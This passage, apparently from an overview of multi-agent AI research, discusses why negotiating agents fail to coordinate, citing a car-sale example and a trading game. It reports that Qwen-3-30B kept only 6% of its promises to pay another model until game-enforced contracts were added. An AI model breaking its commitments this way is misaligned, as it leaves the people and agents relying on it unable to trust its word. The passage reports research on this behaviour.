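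Correct beliefs about a partner may also not be enough for agents to coordinate. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents with information about the other side formed fairly accurate beliefs about it but still failed to coordinate. In one car sale, the buyer offered a larger down payment in return for a trade-in allowance of $7,000. The seller then offered accessories in return for lowering the allowance back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible exchange, but the two canceled out.

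It can be hard to tell whether differing beliefs or differing goals are the cause, because an agent's choices depend on both, as with the responder who rejected low offers. But some remedies work in both cases. In a trading game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all of its promises to pay for GPT-4.1's moves, and Qwen-3-30B kept 6%. When the models could write contracts that the game enforced, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B cooperated. Neither had to change its opinion of the other, because the contract made the promised transfers automatically.
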